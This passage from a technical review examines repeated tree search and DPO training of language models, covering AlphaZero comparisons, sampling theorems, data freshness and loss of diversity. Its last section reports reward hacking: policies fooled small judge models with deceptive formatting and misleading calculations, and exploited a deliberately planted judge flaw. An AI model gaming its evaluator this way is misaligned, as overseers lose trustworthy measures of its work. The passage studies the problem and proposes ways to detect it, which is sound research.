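*MCTS-EP* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop for agents in simulated homes and an online shop. The authors start from expert demonstrations, and in each round they fine-tune the agent on successful paths, then run DPO on sibling actions. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks such as putting a clean pan on a counter, the agent succeeded 92 per cent of the time from text descriptions and 87 per cent from images. These figures are for the whole procedure, so they don't isolate the effect of repetition.

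There is better evidence that training improves a policy's search. Xie and colleagues' search found a correct answer to 85.8 per cent of GSM8K problems before preference training and 90.2 per cent afterwards. On ARC-Challenge, the figure rose from 83.0 to 92.1 per cent. The search checks its attempts against the known answer, so these figures do not measure accuracy on new questions, but the increases mean that later rounds have more successful paths to learn from. *SEEA-R1* (2025), which trains with a tree-based policy gradient instead of DPO, reports a similar trend. With 15 search steps, the average reward was about 0.7 for the model from round 1 and 0.8 for the one from round 12.

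### Where the analogy with AlphaZero stops

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, improves through the same kind of loop. Its network proposes moves, the search improves on them, and training brings the network's proposals closer to the search's results. Xie and colleagues cite it as their inspiration.

The two methods differ in what they fit. AlphaZero fits the policy to the search's visit distribution. In its simplest form, this part of the loss is

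$$-\sum_a\frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}\log\pi_\theta(a|s).$$

With 16, 8 and 4 visits, steps A, B and C have target probabilities of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The loss is lowest when the policy gives exactly these probabilities, so training stops changing the policy once it matches them.

DPO fits only the selected comparisons. Training on the pair A over C directly adjusts only the odds between A and C, so any change in B's probability is a side effect. Smoothing the label with visit counts, as Xie and colleagues do, doesn't reproduce AlphaZero's target, because DPO measures change from the reference policy. AlphaZero's target makes A twice as likely as B. Even with $\beta=1$, the smoothed loss would make A only 1.5 times as likely as B, because the reference policy favours B.

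Board games also suit the loop better. A position has a limited list of legal moves, and the rules determine who has won. A language model can write endless next steps, and the search tries only a handful of them. Xu and colleagues argue that tree search suits household agents because their possible actions are few and distinct. The record for language models in general is mixed. According to *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the DeepSeek-R1 report describes difficulty in repeatedly improving a model through its own tree search.

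### Two theorems about sampling

Xie and colleagues give a theoretical reason for searching again with the latest policy. Suppose a question $x$ has one best answer $y^*$ and $n$ worse ones. In each of $M$ rounds, a sampling distribution supplies two different answers, and $y^*$ wins whenever it is one of them. Training then reduces the DPO loss on every pair to zero.

The first theorem covers a fixed sampling distribution, as when someone collects all the pairs before training. Suppose that each draw produces a certain bad answer $\bar y$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$, while the policy at some round gives it a probability of at least $c$. Then, with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon M$, some policy has zero loss on every pair and yet satisfies

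$$\pi_\theta(y^*|x)\le 1-c.$$

The proof uses the fact that the loss on a pair is zero whenever the rejected answer has zero probability, regardless of the other answers. If $\bar y$ never enters a pair, nothing in the loss lowers its probability. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 100 rounds, the chance that it never appears is at least 80 per cent. After 1,000 rounds this lower bound falls to about 14 per cent, so a fixed distribution can also work if it covers every answer and supplies enough samples.

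In the second theorem, each round samples from the latest policy. Every policy with zero loss on all the pairs then satisfies

$$\pi_\theta(y^*|x)=1\qquad\text{if } M>n+1.$$

The losing answer in each round ends up with zero probability, so the policy can't generate it again. Each round therefore eliminates at least one bad answer, until only $y^*$ remains.

If A is the best of the three siblings and a fixed dataset contains only the preference for A over C, training may never lower B's probability. When search and training repeat, the model stops sampling C after the first round, so the next search samples A and B and rejects B.

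These guarantees depend on strong idealisations. The number of possible answers, $n$, must be finite, and for text of any length it is so large that a guarantee requiring $n+1$ rounds is of no practical use. The proof also needs the loss from all earlier rounds to stay at zero, but no finite margin gives a loss of zero, and the published algorithm trains each round only on its newest pairs. The first theorem shows that a bad policy can fit the data, not that training would find it. A real network might lower the probability of an unseen bad answer because it resembles a rejected one.

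The concern about fixed data applies even when training doesn't drive the loss to zero. Kim and colleagues assume noisy Bradley-Terry labels, which give the loss a finite minimum, and still find that the data determine the odds among the texts they contain but not how much probability goes to all other texts.

### What repetition added in the experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the loop in 2024 on Mistral 7B, which they had first fine-tuned on about 540,000 mathematics and programming problems. In the fixed-data variant, the initial policy ran all the searches. The table shows accuracy in per cent. SciQ is a set of science questions not used in training.

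| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 75.9 | 28.9 | 60.6 | 80.8 |
| Step pairs, fixed data | 79.9 | 31.9 | 70.8 | 87.4 |
| Whole-answer pairs, fresh data | 79.7 | 32.9 | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| Step pairs, fresh data | 80.7 | 32.2 | 76.4 | 88.5 |
| The same, with worked solutions in the search | 81.8 | 34.7 | – | – |

On mathematics, most of the gain came without repetition. Fresh step pairs beat fixed ones by only 0.8 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH. Xie and colleagues suggest that fixed data does well because the earlier fine-tuning had already covered similar problems. Step pairs also did worse than whole-answer pairs on MATH unless the search could use worked solutions.

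Fresh data seems to matter more on ARC-Challenge, where it added 5.6 points. But the fixed-data run used 19.2 per cent of the training questions and the fresh-data run used 47.8 per cent, so some of the gap may come from the amount of training. Step pairs beat whole answers by 1.1 points on the same test. That is about 13 questions if the team used the standard test set of 1,172, which is within sampling error. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, step pairs scored 74.8 per cent and whole answers 63.1, but the model scored 79.3 when fine-tuned to answer directly, without reasoning.

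#### Against sampling and voting

A simpler way to use extra computation is to leave the model unchanged, sample many answers to each question and take the most common one. On SciQ, the accuracy of this voting method levelled off at around 84 per cent, while the trained model reached 88.6 per cent with a single answer. On MATH, voting passed 35 per cent and was still improving with more samples, while the trained model stayed near 32.2 per cent.

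Voting requires extra computation for every new question, whereas training requires a large amount once. The search took about two minutes per question, so a full pass over the 24,000 mathematics questions would take about 30 days on one A100 processor. In practice, accuracy usually stopped improving after about 30 per cent of the data.

#### Rise and fall across rounds

Accuracy on ARC-Challenge peaked, dipped and recovered in cycles as search and training were repeated. Xie and colleagues explain this with a case like the three siblings. In one round, A is preferred to B, so training makes B less likely. If the policy still generates B sometimes, a later round may prefer B to C, and training then makes B more likely again. They recommend training for longer on each round's pairs before searching again, although longer training also allows more harm from likelihood displacement.

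Later measurements on whole answers, rather than trees, show similar reversals. In *TPMM-DPO* (2026), repeated DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.7 per cent in its second round and fell to 23.4 in its third. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), INPO, an established method, fell from 52.37 to 50.83 on Arena-Hard between its second and third rounds, though other methods kept improving. The paper averages three training runs per method, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the fall.

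### How fresh the pairs must be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that writes the training answers receives the latest parameters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, pairing a random correct answer to each mathematics problem with a random wrong one. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Answers come from | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
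|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| The initial model throughout | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| A copy refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| A copy refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| The latest model at every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |

Refreshing the model clearly helped, but doing so at every update was no better than every 100. This is encouraging for tree search, because searches for the next 100 updates could run in parallel. In Xie and colleagues' set-up, with 32 questions to a batch, those searches would cover 3,200 questions and take roughly 107 processor-hours. But the safe interval depends on the task. On open-ended chat requests, refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable, so the team used intervals of 5 and 10.

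Fresh answers may also reduce likelihood displacement. The chosen answers' log-probabilities did not fall much in these runs, and adding a likelihood term did not help.

Repeating search and training also requires deciding whether to update the reference policy between rounds. If it is updated, $\beta$ limits the change within each round but not the total change. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, however, keeping the reference policy fixed led to a collapse in answer length and to lower reward. *TPMM-DPO* merges models from earlier rounds into the next reference policy. Its third-round win rate was 31.6 per cent with a simple average of those models and 38.8 per cent with learned weights.

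### Node values that go out of date

A node value describes the policy that ran the search. Suppose training raises the success rate after A from 0.75 to 0.80 and after C from 0.25 to 0.70, because the policy has learned to finish well from either. The true gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.10, but a graded label from the old tree still records 0.50. If C had overtaken A, a binary label preferring A would also be wrong.

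The results on refresh intervals don't settle how much this matters, because Lanchantin and colleagues labelled finished mathematics answers. Old pairs of that kind can become unrepresentative, but their labels stay correct however the policy changes. The label on a step pair can become wrong as the policy changes.

AlphaLLM-CPL comes closest to testing the effect of outdated values with trees, because Wang and colleagues reused the pairs from one search for several passes without updating the reward gaps. Accuracy fell on the second pass with shuffled pairs, and outdated values and ordinary overfitting could both have contributed. Sorting the same pairs prevented the fall, which suggests that the values were still usable.

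No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how quickly node values become outdated. A simple test would be to save the sibling states, run new rollouts from them after each round, and count how many pairs have changed order. This would require enough new rollouts to distinguish real changes from sampling noise.

### Siblings that become near-copies

As training concentrates probability on a few steps, the search finds fewer alternatives to compare. Under the reference policy, three steps sampled from the example state are identical 12 per cent of the time. Under the optimal policy for $\beta=0.1$, which gives A a probability of 0.896, three samples are identical 72 per cent of the time, and ten are identical a third of the time.

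This is harmless if A is the best step, but it does damage if there is a better step that the policy now almost never generates, or if the remaining siblings are rewordings of A whose order depends on chance.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran four rounds in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote and scored whole answers, then trained on its best and worst. The chosen and rejected answers grew more alike, and the gap between their GPT-4o-mini scores shrank ninefold. They prove that the difference between the two gradients in the DPO update is at most a constant times the distance between the answers' internal representations, so the update shrinks to zero as those representations converge. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 still rose every round, from 11.0 to 19.7 per cent, so training had not yet collapsed.

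Their main remedy is to take the rejected answer from the initial model when that model's worst answer scores lower than the current model's worst answer. This alone raised the win rate after four rounds to 29.1 per cent. Doing the same in a tree would require the initial policy to generate extra siblings from states that the current policy reaches. The current policy might then learn to avoid the initial policy's style rather than a mistake.

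Other measurements suggest that the loss of variety depends on the task and on earlier training. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Under both DPO and GRPO, entropy fell sharply in mathematics training with refreshed answers, but less on chat. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two lines of models from the same base. In the reasoning line, fine-tuning removed 62 per cent of the base model's diversity before DPO, which then slightly increased diversity on three mathematics and programming tasks. The lost variety was mainly in meaning rather than wording, so removing siblings with matching text would not restore it.

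Near-copies also waste search effort. UCT keeps a separate visit count for each branch, so a reworded version of a well-explored idea gets a fresh exploration bonus. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with $m$ equivalent versions of every inferior option, searching with separate counts eventually loses $m$ times as much reward as searching with shared ones. They instead train a small network to predict random labels of +1 and −1 from the policy's hidden states. For a state seen $n$ times, the best prediction is the average of its $n$ random labels, and the expected square of that average is $1/n$. A small prediction therefore indicates a familiar state, and similar states get similar predictions. Using these estimates in place of visit counts, in both training and testing, raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 4.96 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.37 for Qwen3-4B.

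The experiments used policy-gradient training, and the reported results don't show whether near-copies became more common from round to round. This also seems to be unreported for DPO on sibling pairs. *DIVE* (2025), which repeats preference training on whole answers, counters the loss of variety by sampling more answers per question and selecting from the data of all earlier rounds. Keeping old pairs also brings training closer to the assumption, in Xie and colleagues' proof, that earlier comparisons stay learned. However, keeping old step pairs would mean reusing outdated node values.

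*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) ran up to six rounds of DPO on a model that describes another model's internal states in words. The gains shrank after the first few rounds while the text within each output became more repetitive, so the team chose the final model by validation score instead of using the one from the last round.

### A policy that learns to please its judge

If a judge model scores the steps, every round rewards whatever the judge overrates. The search makes this worse by favouring high-scoring steps, and the next policy then writes more of the steps the judge overrates. Xie and colleagues' scoring rule limits the damage by ranking every wrong final answer below every correct one, but this only works for tasks with a checkable answer.

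*RLSR* (2025) reports that policies trained with reinforcement learning soon fooled small judge models with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, but did not fool GPT-4o. A flaw in a judge does no harm until the policy finds it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a judge was built to accept every answer in a certain format, and the policy exploited this systematically from step 150, after about 300 such answers had been accepted. In a run where the policy had not been primed to use the format, it used it in only 5 of 76,800 samples and did not go on to exploit the flaw. Tree search might find such flaws sooner, since it tries many alternatives and returns to those that score well.

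In iterative DPO, the clearest signs of exploitation come from Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, which used a reward model to select the preference pairs. Answers grew longer over time because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The trained model improved greatly on chat tests, but its Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. This drop may be due to forgetting rather than exploitation, but the reward model's score did not show it.

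A policy that judges its own outputs adds another difficulty, because the judge changes in every round. When Wang and colleagues replaced self-scoring with a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, both ordinary self-rewarding and their own method improved. A separate 6-billion-parameter judge did only about as well as self-scoring, so separating the judge from the policy was not enough by itself to improve results.

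No published work seems to measure exploitation of the judge over successive rounds when a judge scores the search tree. Lv and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO with a judge model scoring the steps, and half the weight in their final ranking goes to whether the answer is correct. They report accuracy only for the finished model. Scoring each round's chosen steps with a second judge not used in training would reveal exploitation, because the first judge's scores would keep rising while the second's levelled off or fell.
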